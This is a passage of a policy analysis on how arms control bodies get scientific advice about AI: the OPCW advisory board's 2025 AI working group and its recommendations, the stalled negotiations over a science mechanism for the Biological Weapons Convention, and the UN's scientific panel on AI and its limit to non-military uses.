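Article VIII of the treaty requires the Conference of the States Parties to direct the Director-General, who heads the OPCW's Secretariat, to set up the Board. The Board advises the Director-General so that he can give specialised scientific advice to the Conference, the Executive Council or individual member states. He decides what to recommend to governments. They don't approve the Board's text before it reaches him, so the scientists don't have to negotiate each sentence with diplomats. Because the treaty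 requires the Board, member states that dislike its findings can't get rid of it by refusing to renew a mandate.

The Board has 25 members. Governments nominate candidates, and the Director-General chooses among them based on their expertise in relevant fields, while also seeking a spread of regions. Members serve for three years, can serve a second term, and do the work alongside their regular jobs. They sit as individuals rather than as delegates, though some are employed by governments or armed forces.

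At a typical session, the Board hears outside specialists and OPCW staff, then writes a report. In 2024 it had seven outside briefings, on subjects including persistent nerve agents, drones and laboratory automation (OPCW, 2024). It also writes a long survey of scientific developments before each review conference. It gave advice before members made decisions on Novichok nerve agents and incapacitating chemicals. The Biological Weapons Convention has no such board, though its members are negotiating over one.

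When a subject needs more time or different specialists than the Board has, the Director-General can consult the Board and set up a temporary working group, which has a fixed end date and can include people from outside the Board. The Director-General writes the group's terms of reference and appoints its chair. The group reports its findings to the Board, which considers them and makes recommendations to the Director-General. When the group's term ends, the Board and the Director-General review its work and decide whether it should continue.

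### The working group on AI

The Board had been following AI for years before it had a working group on the subject. Its 2018 survey included a section on big data, informatics and AI, and in June 2022 it held a two-day workshop on AI in chemistry. In 2024 the Board recommended a working group (OPCW, 2025), and Fernando Arias, then Director-General, announced one that July. The group worked from 1 January to 31 December 2025 and published its 120-page report, *Artificial Intelligence* (OPCW, 2026), in March 2026.

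Arias asked for the state of the art and the near-term prospects in six areas:

- predicting how to synthesise a chemical;
- automated and remote production;
- data curation, protection and reliability;
- predicting the properties of chemicals and the spectra that identify them;
- combining readings from several sensors;
- simulation and training.

In each area, the group had to identify what had newly become possible, which obstacles would probably remain, and what outside factors could speed up or slow adoption. He also asked about signs of misuse, existing safeguards, effects on verification, and which AI tools the OPCW could already use. Only the first two areas are mainly about making chemicals, which meant that much of the report would cover how the organisation could use AI itself.

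The 15 members represented 14 countries. Three sat on the Board, including the chair, Catharina Müller-Buschbaum, who works for the consulting firm Accenture. The others came from universities, an Austrian army centre for defence against chemical and similar weapons, a Chinese research academy, Google DeepMind and a few other organisations. The members divided into four subgroups: synthesis and automation; data; prediction and sensors; and training. The four subgroup leaders listed in OPCW slides included the Google DeepMind scientist and an Austrian colonel. The group was much more international than the Hamburg survey's all-Western panel, though no member worked at an institution in Russia or India.

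Company scientists know the tools best, but their employers have a stake in the advice. One member worked for Chemical.AI, which sells synthesis-planning software, and a colleague of his was among the invited speakers. The group later recommended that the OPCW keep a list of suppliers of such software. The published list of members gives their employers but no declarations of interest, which would have taken little effort to add. None of this suggests that anyone biased the findings, and a group without industry members would have known less.

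The full group met in The Hague in April 2025 and in Shanghai in June. It met again in September at the OPCW's chemistry centre, according to the OPCW's *Summary of the Third Meeting* (2025). Between meetings, members talked online. They heard 26 presentations: 13 by invited experts, ten by members and three by Secretariat staff who work on verification and inspections. They also drew on published research and on the experience of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites and has built AI tools for its paperwork. The group agreed the findings by consensus.

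The group ran no experiments of its own, including uplift trials. Its report is mainly expert judgement, supported by other people's research that varies in quality by subject. On document processing, the group could learn from an inspectorate that already uses a system for it. On data management, the group repeats a claim from Precisely, a company that sells data-quality software, that financial firms cut the time needed to prepare data for AI by about 75 per cent.

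Over several months, the group also used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to combine members' contributions into draft text about AI, which the experts then reviewed. The group concluded that people and AI had produced better work together than either could have alone, but it described no comparison that would show this.

### Planning software and rented laboratories

Chemists often plan a synthesis by starting from the molecule they want and working backwards to simpler ingredients, a method called retrosynthesis. Software trained on large collections of known reactions can now propose routes with several steps and suggest reagents and conditions for each step. Some companies offer this software online, and others install it on a customer's computers. Some of it is free to download, and some suppliers do little or nothing to check who their users are.

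The OPCW group names several traditional barriers to making a chemical weapon: tacit knowledge of how to troubleshoot reactions and run them at a larger scale, ingredients, equipment and suppliers. The group concluded that AI can make planning easier and shorten the search for a workable route. Someone with a plan still needs ingredients and equipment, however, and the group did not rank the remaining barriers, although its terms of reference had asked about lasting obstacles. The report doesn't establish whether planning was ever the main barrier.

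Automated laboratories matter more to the argument because they could affect the hands-on work itself. In a cloud laboratory, a customer sends instructions over the internet and robots at the provider's site carry out the experiment. The group cites a RAND study that identified 15 such providers. In a self-driving laboratory, software also picks the next experiment based on the last result. Both are still most common in advanced research, but suppliers increasingly sell them as standard modules. Combined with planning software, they could in principle let someone design and make a complex molecule without doing any of the laboratory work by hand. Authorities that watch for suspicious purchases of chemicals and equipment would then see only some of the relevant activity.

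The work still requires skill, but the provider supplies it. Its engineers keep the machines running, and its staff can look at what a customer has ordered. An unskilled customer therefore depends less on training and more on finding a provider that doesn't question orders. This makes checks on customers much more important, and the group mostly discusses safeguards of that kind. Suppliers could verify a user's identity and purpose, block attempts to design prohibited chemicals, and test their software for dangerous abilities before releasing it. The group took these ideas largely from work on biological tools and laboratory services, and thought they might apply to chemistry too.

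The group's evidence leaves unclear how far dependence on hands-on skill has declined. The group relies mostly on review articles, which describe what automated systems can do when used by the researchers who build them. It cites no source for its boldest passage, which is about AI agents that pursue a broad goal for long periods with little guidance. It also takes the 2022 drug-discovery experiment as a sign that such models can reduce the expertise needed to explore dangerous chemicals, though the experiment did not test that.

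The biology trials are a reason for caution, because AI helped novices greatly with on-screen tasks but not clearly with laboratory work. Chemistry could be different, especially if robots do the laboratory work. Researchers could help settle the question with a harmless trial in which chemistry students plan and make an ordinary compound, half of them using planning software, and the researchers record where each student gets stuck. A panel of part-time experts with a one-year mandate could hardly have organised this. The OPCW, which has its own laboratory, might be able to, and the group did recommend "targeted exercises to explore real-world use cases".

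### Signs of misuse

Arias had asked what red flags could reveal misuse of AI. The OPCW group suggested four as a starting point:

- someone acquires or makes toxic or listed chemicals, or new relatives of them, without a legitimate reason;
- a user sends unusual queries to a synthesis-planning service;
- a user hides behind anonymous access for sensitive queries;
- someone works rapidly through new precursors with no clear commercial or research purpose.

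The group counts accidents as misuse too, for example when someone without enough expertise trusts a program's output. It wants the OPCW to develop the list, perhaps in workshops with experts from member states, and to keep updating it.

Any such list is hard to use because honest chemists vastly outnumber poisoners, and drug companies work rapidly through new molecules every day. Suppose, for illustration, that a service has 100,000 users, 10 of them malicious, and that a red flag catches 90 per cent of the malicious users but also 1 per cent of the honest ones. It would pick out 9 malicious users and about 1,000 honest ones, so fewer than one flagged user in a hundred would be a real threat. Few authorities have the staff to investigate so many false alarms.

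Requiring two flags works far better than relying on one. If a second flag has the same error rates and the two are independent, about 8 malicious users and 10 honest ones will trigger both, and nearly half of those cases would warrant a visit. In practice the flags won't be fully independent, since a toxicologist may trigger both for legitimate reasons. Combining the flags is also difficult because the software company has the queries, while a customs office or chemical supplier has the purchase records, and the company may be in another country. A list of indicators will help national authorities only if somebody can bring these records together.

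Some users would leave no queries for authorities to examine, because anyone can install open-source planning software on their own computer, where no supplier sees what they ask. For those users, authorities would have only the physical signs they have always looked for.

The group also wants the OPCW to use the same tools. It recommends mapping the chemicals that resemble known warfare agents and looking for new ways to make such agents from ingredients not on any control list. Inspectors would learn where the Schedules have gaps and could prepare their detectors for substances that nobody has used yet. But a map of the gaps would also be useful to an attacker. The group proposes isolated computers for the OPCW's declarations and for a staff chatbot, yet it attaches no security conditions to the mapping recommendation, where a leak might do more harm.

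### A short horizon

The group focused on AI developments directly relevant to the OPCW's work and left aside "speculative or long-term technological possibilities". This was sensible because governments can check claims about existing tools, and 15 people from different countries can agree on them more easily. Speculation has also embarrassed assessors before, as it did over 3D printing.

In AI, however, developments that seem long-term can arrive within a year, as the gap between OpenAI's July and November models on the Zero Energy test showed. Something a working group sets aside in January as speculative may be on sale before its report comes out. The treaty's review conferences are about five years apart, so its members need some idea of what may be coming well before it is certain. The group could have added a short chapter, clearly marked as low-confidence, that set out a few possible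 developments and the early signs of each for later assessors to check.

The group concluded that no single, time-limited assessment can remain sufficient given the pace of change, and it recommended that the OPCW keep monitoring AI. Staff could make periodic assessments, the organisation could convene experts, the Board could form smaller focus groups, or they could combine these approaches. The group set no timetable and did not say who should take charge.

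In 2025 the OPCW introduced an AI-supported platform at its chemistry centre that scans scientific publications, patents and news for relevant trends. Staff can use such a platform to learn that a new kind of automated laboratory exists, but someone still has to find out what an untrained person could do with one.

### The recommendations

The OPCW group made 16 recommendations under five headings.

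| Heading | Number | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| Continued monitoring | 2 | Keep assessing AI in general and automated laboratories in particular |
| Outreach and engagement | 4 | Work with other organisations, AI developers and scientific journals; track suppliers of synthesis software; develop indicators of misuse |
| Verification | 3 | Use AI to process declarations, look for anomalies and identify chemicals |
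| Organisational readiness and training | 5 | Hire AI specialists; build a secure chatbot and virtual-reality training; map chemicals related to known agents |
| Capacity building | 2 | Train member states and pair those with advanced AI skills with those that have fewer |

The case for using AI on declarations is the strongest of these, because the group could describe the problem precisely. About 90 countries send the OPCW declarations of their chemical activities. Nearly a third of them use non-standard formats, some handwritten, which staff have to type in by hand. Declarations run from half a page to more than 2,000 pages. If the data were searchable, the Secretariat could more easily notice when one country's declared exports of a listed chemical don't match another's declared imports. The group proposed a small pilot in which experts check each record before approving it. The system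 would follow the IAEA's practice of keeping every document exactly as the state submitted it, including any mistakes.

None of the 16 recommendations would change the treaty or its Schedules, or limit what AI developers may build. The OPCW has no mandate to regulate the misuse of AI, as the group points out, so the group could only suggest that the organisation talk to suppliers and contribute to standards. This narrow mandate kept the group to questions that chemists can answer and probably made consensus easier. But governments would need another source of advice on whether states should agree on limits for AI in chemistry.

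### What governments did with the report

CBW Events' *OPCW institutional documents* dates the report to 3 March 2026 and the OPCW's press release, which called it a "landmark", to 11 March. Between those dates, in the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), Arias called the report "a relevant document" and said that members should have it as a basis for discussion. He added that the Board still had to adopt it formally and that he would then need to endorse it.

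Publishing first gave governments the findings about two months before the Board's next session, which was due to begin on 5 May. This was sensible for a fast-moving subject, although it meant delegations were discussing a text the Board had not yet adopted. Even so, the findings came out 20 months after Arias announced the group.

The Council discussed emerging technologies at the same session, held on 10–13 March. Secretariat staff briefed it on the working groups on AI and on chemical forensics, and 18 delegations spoke. The OPCW's *Report of the 111th Session of the Executive Council* (2026) records no decision on the subject. The *Statement of the European Union* (Attas, 2026) welcomed the work of the Board and the Secretariat on AI's risks and opportunities.

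India (2026) was more guarded. It took note of the recommendations and asked for consultations among members on how to put them into practice. It said any use of AI in the Secretariat must preserve human oversight and keep data secure. It also wanted members to consider the cost and the possible effects on the Secretariat's structure and priorities. These are reasonable concerns about a system that would process countries' confidential declarations, but addressing them will take time.

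The Director-General normally comments on the report of each Board session in a formal note. The OPCW's *Response to the Report of the Thirty-Ninth Session* (2025) came about two months after the spring 2025 session. On that pattern, a response to the AI report might have come in the summer of 2026. By the time the Conference of the States Parties met in November, Sabrina Dallafior had succeeded Arias. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) focused its coverage of her opening statement on progress in Syria, where inspectors had verified the destruction of 42 previously undeclared aerial bombs. By early December, no endorsement from either Director-General had come to light, nor had any decision by the Council or the Conference on the recommendations.

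Nobody is obliged to act on the recommendations. The Director-General can probably start some of the work on their own authority, such as expert meetings or a small pilot, but most of it needs money. The EU and the United States paid for the working group's activities, and China hosted its Shanghai meeting. This voluntary funding allowed the group to start without a budget dispute, though it also gives donors some influence over which subjects get studied. Because the donors included rivals, it is harder to argue that any one of them steered the result.

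Carrying out the advice would cost far more than writing it, and the OPCW is short of cash. Late payments by members forced it to take €3 million from its reserve fund in 2025, according to the OPCW statement of March 2026. Arias also warned that inspectors might not complete the 210 industry inspections planned for 2026, partly because of travel costs and security conditions. Data scientists would compete with inspectors for the same money. Members had approved the budget for 2026 and 2027 before the report came out, so a large new AI programme will need donations or money from other work, or will have to wait until 2028.

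## Building a scientific advice mechanism for the Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention has no equivalent of the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board. For half a century its members have reviewed science themselves, mostly in meetings of government delegations. In 2022 they agreed to work towards a standing mechanism, but four years later they still disagreed about how it should operate.

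### Reviewing science without a board

Article XII of the treaty requires a conference reviewing how the treaty is working to take new scientific and technological developments into account, but it doesn't specify who should assess them. From the first review conference, in 1980, governments did this by submitting papers on whatever subjects they chose. A country with many laboratories could write a thorough survey, but most countries submitted nothing, and nobody was responsible for reconciling conflicting papers.

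Biology can also change a lot in five years. In 2012, a year after one review conference and four years before the next, researchers published CRISPR, a gene-editing method that made it much easier to alter an organism's DNA. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, two days after the 2022 conference opened, so the 2027 conference will be the first since chatbots came into wide use.

Members tried to fill the gap with yearly meetings. Science was a standing item on their agenda from 2012 to 2015, and from 2018 a separate Meeting of Experts spent two days a year on it. Delegations heard presentations and discussed national papers, but nobody had to turn these into a joint assessment. The meetings also depended on political agreement. Members could not agree on a work programme at the 2016 review conference and settled one only at their annual meeting in 2017. The pandemic repeatedly delayed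 the 2020 meetings, as a UN conference document records.

Some of the most useful work happened outside the treaty. Spiez CONVERGENCE, the Swiss conference series that prompted the 2022 drug-discovery experiment, began in 2014 and usually takes place every two years. There, scientists, company researchers and arms control officials discuss where chemistry and biology are merging. The organisers can invite anyone, and no delegation has to approve their report, so they can raise questions that no government has asked. But the conference has no mandate from the treaty's members, who do not have to respond to anything discussed there.

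These arrangements could bring a new technique to delegates' attention, but they were much worse at establishing its importance, because nobody was responsible for finding out whether an untrained group could use it or whether it was better than older methods. The International Science Council (2025), a worldwide federation of scientific organisations, called for a dedicated body to assess new technologies systematically and continuously. The body would scan for early signs of change and work through possible futures, which the OPCW's AI group mostly chose not to do.

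### The draft mechanism

The 2022 review conference gave a working group, open to all members, 60 days of substantive meetings over four years to recommend ways of strengthening the treaty. One of its tasks was to design a mechanism for scientific advice. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) combines a small board with a body open to everyone:

| Body | Members | Task | Regular meetings |
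|---|---|---|---|
| Review Group | One expert from each member state that nominates one | A broad review of the assigned topics | Four days a year |
| Reporting Committee | Up to 25 experts from the Review Group | Findings and recommendations on the same topics | Two meetings a year, three days each |
| Temporary working group | Up to 15 experts, including outsiders | One narrow subject, for a limited time | As needed |

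All three would only advise. Members' compulsory dues would pay for the regular meetings, the committee's participation costs and three new posts in the Implementation Support Unit, the treaty's secretariat in Geneva. The unit has only about four staff, so this would be a large expansion, but a necessary one, since experts with other jobs can't read and draft much in six days of committee meetings.

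The draft's timetable is slow for a subject like AI. States would assign topics at their annual meeting, normally in December. The Review Group would meet within the next 90 days and the committee twice during the year, and their reports would reach states the following December. If a new technique appeared in January, just after states had chosen the topics, the experts might not report on it for nearly two years.

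A temporary working group could be quicker. According to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), delegates agreed in February 2026 that a new group would need 60 days' notice before it met, which its members could shorten in urgent cases. But under the 2025 draft, states would have to approve both the group's creation and its membership by a written silence procedure, in which a proposal passes unless a state objects. A single government could therefore block a study by objecting at either stage.

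### A small board or an open body

International organisations already have several kinds of scientific advisory body that the BWC could copy. UNIDIR's *Exploring Science and Technology Review Mechanisms Under the BWC* (2023) refers to the boards that advise the OPCW, the International Criminal Court and the UN Secretary-General, as well as the European Union's advice mechanism. A small board is cheaper, and its members can get to know each other's work and speak frankly. But most countries have nobody on it, and a government that had no part in an unwelcome finding can easily dismiss it.

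An open body lets every member take part, and countries with little biotechnology may learn a lot from it. They also know things a board of specialists from rich countries might miss. Uganda's delegate told the August 2026 session that his country has many disease outbreaks, and that he would be shocked if people discussed such matters without representation from places like his. Panama's delegate argued that Latin America, Africa and Europe are vulnerable in different ways. But an open body can grow very large, and the more it resembles an ordinary diplomatic meeting, the more likely its members are to arrive with instructions from their governments.

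In 2024, 38 experts from 32 countries met in Trieste, Italy, for a trial run of providing scientific advice on the treaty. They assessed how AI would affect the treaty, a demanding test because the subject needs both biologists and computer scientists. The group was closer in size to the proposed committee than to the Review Group, which would be about five times as large as the Trieste meeting if all of the treaty's nearly 190 members nominated an expert. The trial is therefore a better guide to running the committee than to getting the open Review Group to agree on a text. It also could not reproduce the pressure on experts whose own governments had nominated them and would receive the report.

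Even 25 members may be too few to cover the subject. *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (Khotcholava, 2026) includes threats to agriculture, threats to materiel (military equipment and supplies) and AI-enabled risks among the dangers the treaty has to address. A committee chosen mainly for its knowledge of human disease might have no plant pathologist and nobody who knows which microbes damage fuel or plastics. The hybrid design partly solves this because the committee can draw on the much larger Review Group, and temporary groups can bring in outsiders.

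### Who chooses the experts

The Biological Weapons Convention has no official like the OPCW's Director-General to choose its experts. Under the 2025 draft, governments would nominate candidates and the review conference would appoint the 25 experts, seeking a range of disciplines and regions and a balance of men and women. The experts could come from universities, companies, research institutes or armed forces. Delegates have long agreed that the experts should act in their individual capacity, but have had more trouble agreeing how to protect that independence.

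On 18 August 2026, delegations spent much of the afternoon on a sentence about conflicts of interest. It asked each member of the committee and the temporary groups to submit a statement about any activity that could affect their impartiality, or appear to. The UN's *4th Meeting, 9th Session of the Working Group*, an automatic transcript, records wide disagreement. Russia saw no need for the sentence, since the nominating government would be responsible for its expert, and warned that groundless accusations could be used to block someone's work. India suggested making the statements voluntary. France replied that without independent experts the debates would become political. Poland's delegate pointed out that the OPCW's Board has a similar rule and reported never having seen a state abuse it.

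The chair, Ambassador Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer of Brazil, kept asking what would happen if an expert lied, and whether the group should punish the scientist or the country that had sent them. Canada's delegate, who has a scientific background, said that declaring interests is routine in science and isn't meant as a punishment. The United States added that people with interests may be the most experienced candidates, so telling states about the connection matters more than excluding the person. The industry scientists in the OPCW's AI group are an example of such experts.

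Germany noted that earlier versions had dealt with consequences, but delegates had since deleted that language. Under the 2025 draft, the chair of the mechanism could ask a member with a conflict of interest to withdraw from a discussion, and could dismiss someone for breaking the code of conduct. The August sentence called only for a statement, and delegates still couldn't agree on it that day.

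Delegates also failed to settle how to describe the committee's make-up. Most speakers wanted the text to include "equitable geographical representation" and "gender balance", the second of which is standard UN language. The United States wanted neither phrase. But by the end of the week, delegates had agreed on three paragraphs about the committee's composition, including how to replace members who leave between conferences.

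### Who sets the questions and who gets the answers

If states set all the questions, they can limit the experts to subjects they consider relevant, but they may also avoid awkward questions. Experts who choose their own subjects can react faster and might spot a danger before any government knows to ask about it. Under the 2025 draft, review conferences would pick broad themes, states' annual meetings could assign topics within them, and both the experts and individual states could propose topics.

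By August 2026 the wording gave more weight to states. The Review Group would discuss topics assigned by the review conference and any others that states approved. Another paragraph had the mechanism report on new developments "upon [states'] request". On a strict reading, experts who noticed something alarming might have to wait until states asked. On the last day of the session, delegates agreed on a revised version of the paragraph about topics.

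The way officials put a question to scientific experts affects the answer, and the experts may know of something important that the officials didn't think to ask about. Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, thinks many delegates have too simple a picture of this process, in which officials ask a question, experts answer it and officials then act. Few of the negotiators have much experience of scientific advice. Several organisations had helped diplomats learn how it works before the 2022 conference, but CBW Events estimates that perhaps only a handful of those diplomats were still attending by February 2026. *UNIDIR advances dialogue on science and technology for the Biological Weapons Convention* (Lopez Conte, 2026) describes further discussions that UNIDIR has since held on the subject.

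Delegates also disagreed about how often the experts should report and by what route. Russia argued that Article XII makes the five-yearly review conference responsible for considering scientific progress. Britain objected that saving up five annual reports for one conference would seriously undermine their value. Singapore and Germany also wanted more frequent reports, and Panama said things change too fast for states to wait five years. Iran wanted the committee's reports to go through the Review Group, where every member can have an expert. Germany pointed out that this might not work if the committee met after the Review Group.

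A simple misunderstanding also delayed the discussion. The chair asked whether he could "remove the brackets" around a phrase about sending the annual reports to the review conference. Some delegates thought this would keep the phrase, while others thought it would delete it, and they realized this only after agreeing. The chair said they had lost half an hour for nothing.

Delegates reached a compromise the next day. The Review Group will report to states every year, and the review conference will receive a compilation covering five years, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). This gives the Review Group, the open body, a larger role than it had in the 2025 draft, because the committee's work would reach states through it. Britain and Singapore got annual reports, and Russia kept the review conference's role. But delegates had not agreed on what the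 states' annual meeting could do, so the mechanism might produce annual reports that no meeting has the authority to act on.

### The dispute over consensus

The chair had kept two subjects out of the main debate because opinions on them were so far apart. These were the role of the annual meeting and where the text should require decisions "by consensus". That phrase, or proposals to include it, appeared in paragraphs on subjects as different as how experts adopt their reports, how states choose themes and how a review conference renews the mechanism.

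Supporters of consensus among states say that international cooperation depends on it, and a small country may trust a body more if larger countries can't outvote it. But consensus also gives each state a veto, as in the CCW. A further argument against requiring consensus among experts is that whether a technique works doesn't depend on whether everyone at a meeting accepts that it does. However, a finding signed by Russian, American and Iranian scientists is hard for their governments to dismiss.

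The larger the body, the more likely it is that at least one expert will refuse to accept a finding. Suppose each expert has a 2 per cent chance of refusing, whatever the others do. The chance of at least one refusal would be about 40 per cent in a committee of 25 and about 87 per cent in a Review Group of 100. Experts can persuade one another, which would lower these figures, but they may also have governments that want a finding stopped. A rule that lets one refusal block a finding might be tolerable in the committee but could paralyse the open Review Group, through which the reports are now supposed to pass.

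The 2025 draft contains a partial remedy. Experts would adopt their reports by consensus, but each report would include "different and any minority views", so an expert who disagreed could record the disagreement instead of blocking the report. Several of the delegations that wanted consensus reports accepted something like this in February. Such a report could be more useful to a government than a bland agreed sentence, provided that it gave the evidence for each view and the number of experts who held it. Without that, readers might mistake one objection out of 25 for an even split.

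A consensus rule could also determine whether the mechanism survives. In February delegates disagreed over whether each review conference would have to renew the mechanism or whether it would continue until a conference ended it. If conferences decide by consensus, any one state could end the mechanism by blocking a required renewal, or keep it going by blocking a decision to end it. The wording delegates accepted in August calls for a decision on renewal, but they left unsettled whether that decision must be made "by consensus".

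On the last day of the August session, delegates agreed on two paragraphs of the science text by leaving the words "by consensus" for later. They couldn't do the same with a third, according to the UN transcript of the meeting. Pakistan's delegate, who was running the small-group talks on science, asked to add a new compromise version to the draft. Russia wanted the whole paragraph marked as disputed because it was linked to consensus, and Germany then asked to mark the words "by consensus" as well. Russia preferred to return to the chair's earlier version, and Pakistan withdrew its request.

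The secretariat calculated that delegates had by then agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 per cent of the full report, up from about 75 per cent in February. The figure is a weak guide to how close they were to a deal, because it measures the amount of text, and a dispute over two words can hold up everything else. Agreement on each paragraph is also provisional, so any state can withdraw it if the whole package fails.

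### The link to cooperation and assistance

The 2022 conference asked the working group designing the scientific mechanism to design a second one for international cooperation and assistance under Article X, which provides for the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and knowledge among members for peaceful uses of biology. This second mechanism would pay for projects such as training and laboratory capacity. Delegates have tried to give the two equal prominence, even rearranging paragraphs so that the decisions mirror each other.

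The link comes from an old bargain. Many developing countries joined a treaty that restricts what they may do with biology, and they expect help with its peaceful uses in return. They also complain that richer countries refuse them export licences. The exporters answer that they must be free to refuse a sale that might contribute to a weapon. In the 1990s, non-aligned countries pressed for a cooperation committee during negotiations on a legally binding protocol to strengthen the treaty. Those negotiations collapsed in 2001. Developing countries might see a scientific body that only warned of dangers as a source of new reasons to refuse them exports.

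The two mechanisms are also connected in practice, because a country with few laboratories will struggle to nominate a strong expert or use the advice it receives. Under the 2025 draft, the mechanisms would work together to identify discoveries that could open new areas of cooperation.

But compulsory dues would fund the scientific bodies' regular work, while the cooperation fund would depend on donations. India said in August that dues were originally meant to pay for the fund too, and that delegates had changed this in search of consensus. The United States objected to accepting donations from non-members of the treaty, which would exclude the European Union. The Netherlands replied that it was unlikely to contribute if the EU couldn't.

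Some of the arguments were about single words. On 21 August the draft said that the cooperation mechanism's advisory group, the larger of its two bodies, "should" produce a factual report on how members were strengthening cooperation. The United States wanted "may", and Iran wanted something stronger than "should". India had worked out a wider compromise in a small group that included the United States, France, Australia, Italy and Germany on one side and Cuba, Iran, Belarus and China on the other. India told the meeting that the text did not resolve everything, and the United States was not ready to accept one of its main paragraphs.

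Linking the scientific advice mechanism to the one for cooperation under Article X gives countries that care mostly about cooperation a reason to support scientific advice. But it also lets a dispute over trade sanctions or donors block the advice, even if nobody objects to it. Individual delegates have wondered about instead using the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons. The Protocol has no counterpart to Article X, so its members would not have to balance two mechanisms, but CBW Events describes this idea as no more than murmurings.

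Responsibility for the delay is shared fairly widely. Russia and Iran had objected to the general direction of the draft in recent sessions, while the vast majority of delegations broadly supported it. A week before the August session, the two governments agreed to cooperate more closely in international meetings and named this treaty specifically. But the United States was also alone in its positions on the committee's make-up and on donors. Small delegations couldn't attend several negotiating groups at once. When the chair asked everyone to approve one compromise, Australia said it was seeing the text for the first time, though it accepted it later that afternoon.

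### The final session

The working group had hoped to finish in 2025, but CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) records that its December session that year ended without a final report. Its last scheduled session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026 and was due to end on 11 December. Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Chief Warns AI Boosting Biological Weapons Threat* (2026) reports that Guterres opened it with a video message warning that AI could dramatically increase the threat of biological weapons. When the session opened, the group had still not adopted its report, and the mechanism did not exist. The annual meeting of member states, planned for 14 to 16 December, was to choose the dates of the 2027 review conference.

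The working group's report can only recommend the mechanism, and a review conference or a special conference must decide whether to create it. The chair told delegates in August that they might need to find ways for the 2027 conference to put parts of the package into effect at once. Otherwise that conference might only start another process, and members would have to wait until the next one, in 2032, to carry anything out.

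Starting quickly would make it difficult to appoint the first committee. Under a plan that gained support in February, the chair of the mechanism would draw up the list of committee members for the conference to approve, but there would be no chair because the mechanism would not yet exist. Many delegations also want to draw the committee from the Review Group, which would not exist either. CBW Events therefore saw a strong case for a special procedure to appoint the first committee.

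If the working group fails, the 2027 conference could in principle still take up the text, but it would face the same objections with less time to deal with them. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that the process could then collapse and return members to where they were in 2021. Many states would also be reluctant to pay for another four years of talks.

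Even if the review conference meets late in 2027 and sets up the mechanism on the timetable in the 2025 draft, the Review Group would not meet until early 2028. States would receive its first annual report around the end of that year, six years after they agreed to develop a mechanism.

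## United Nations and independent panels that assess AI

The advisory bodies of the chemical and biological weapons treaties deal with AI only where it relates to chemistry or biology. No treaty board covers targeting software, AI in nuclear command or automated hacking. Several other bodies, most of them at the United Nations, study AI or new military technology, and governments could turn to them for arms control advice. The usefulness of each body's advice would depend on its mandate, whether it may examine military uses, who its experts are, whether they can see information that companies and armed forces keep secret, how fast it works, and whether anyone is required to consider its findings.

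### The UN panel on AI

The best-known candidate is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Minkara (2026) traces it to an earlier advisory body to the Secretary-General, which spent nearly a year studying international discussions of AI and concluded that these discussions needed a factual basis. The General Assembly created the Panel by consensus on 26 August 2025 in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (UN General Assembly, 2025). The resolution provides for 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. They publish one summary report each year and can add shorter "thematic briefs" on subjects they choose. They work from existing research and run no trials of their own, and they may inform policy but not prescribe it.

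More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel. Secretary-General António Guterres proposed 40 of them, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026. At most two may share a nationality or an employer. The United States and China have two members each, and Russia has one. Candidates had to disclose anything that might affect their impartiality, and members must continue to do so. In August 2026, delegates to the Biological Weapons Convention did not agree to require as much disclosure. UN staff support the Panel's work, but nobody at the UN reviews its findings before publication.

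The panel's members know AI well. The FAQ lists technical research, applied work, safety, infrastructure, policy and ethics among their backgrounds, but not weapons, military operations or treaty verification. They can judge whether a benchmark is sound, but they would need help to judge whether an army could use a model that did well on it. The resolution limits that help to informal consultation with outside experts.

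### The limit to non-military uses

The main obstacle to using the Panel for arms control is the statement in the resolution's opening paragraph that "activities of the Panel and the Dialogue are limited to the non-military domain". (The Dialogue is a yearly UN meeting on AI governance, created by the same resolution.) A lawyer might argue that this limit is weak, because it appears in the preamble, where resolutions usually give background, and isn't repeated in the numbered paragraphs that set out the Panel's tasks.

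The drafting history suggests otherwise, because negotiators tightened the clause twice. The second revision, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), mentioned the non-military domain only in describing an earlier agreement. In the next draft, the resolution "focuses on" non-military AI and "does not touch" military development or use. The draft of 17 July 2025 also limited the Panel's own activities, in the wording that the Assembly adopted, so that the clause covered the scientists as well as the diplomats.

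The Panel also interprets the limit strictly. Its first publication, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), excludes military applications, lethal autonomous weapons, and the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies as far as this concerns the military domain. But it lists such misuse by non-state actors among the subjects that need more evidence. The Panel can therefore consider a terrorist group's use of a chatbot to plan a chemical or biological attack, but not a government laboratory's use of one for the same work. This division is awkward for the chemical and biological weapons treaties, because their obligations fall on governments.

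The line is also hard to apply. A trial of how much a model helps novices to grow a virus is civilian research, and the Panel could report it. An official could also learn something from it about a state programme, though trained staff with a good laboratory would probably gain from the model in different ways. The Panel can therefore assess much of the evidence on capability, but not what a state would do with that capability or how a rival would respond.

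The UN General Assembly has a separate process for military AI. The 2024 resolution that began it, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, has the opposite gap because it does not cover civilian AI. Together the two resolutions cover both domains on paper, but the most capable models are commercial products that armed forces can also buy, and neither process can follow a model from the company that trained it to the military unit that uses it.

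### The July 2026 report

The Panel first met on 3 March 2026 and released its preliminary report on 1 July. Its first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to a United Nations press release (2026).

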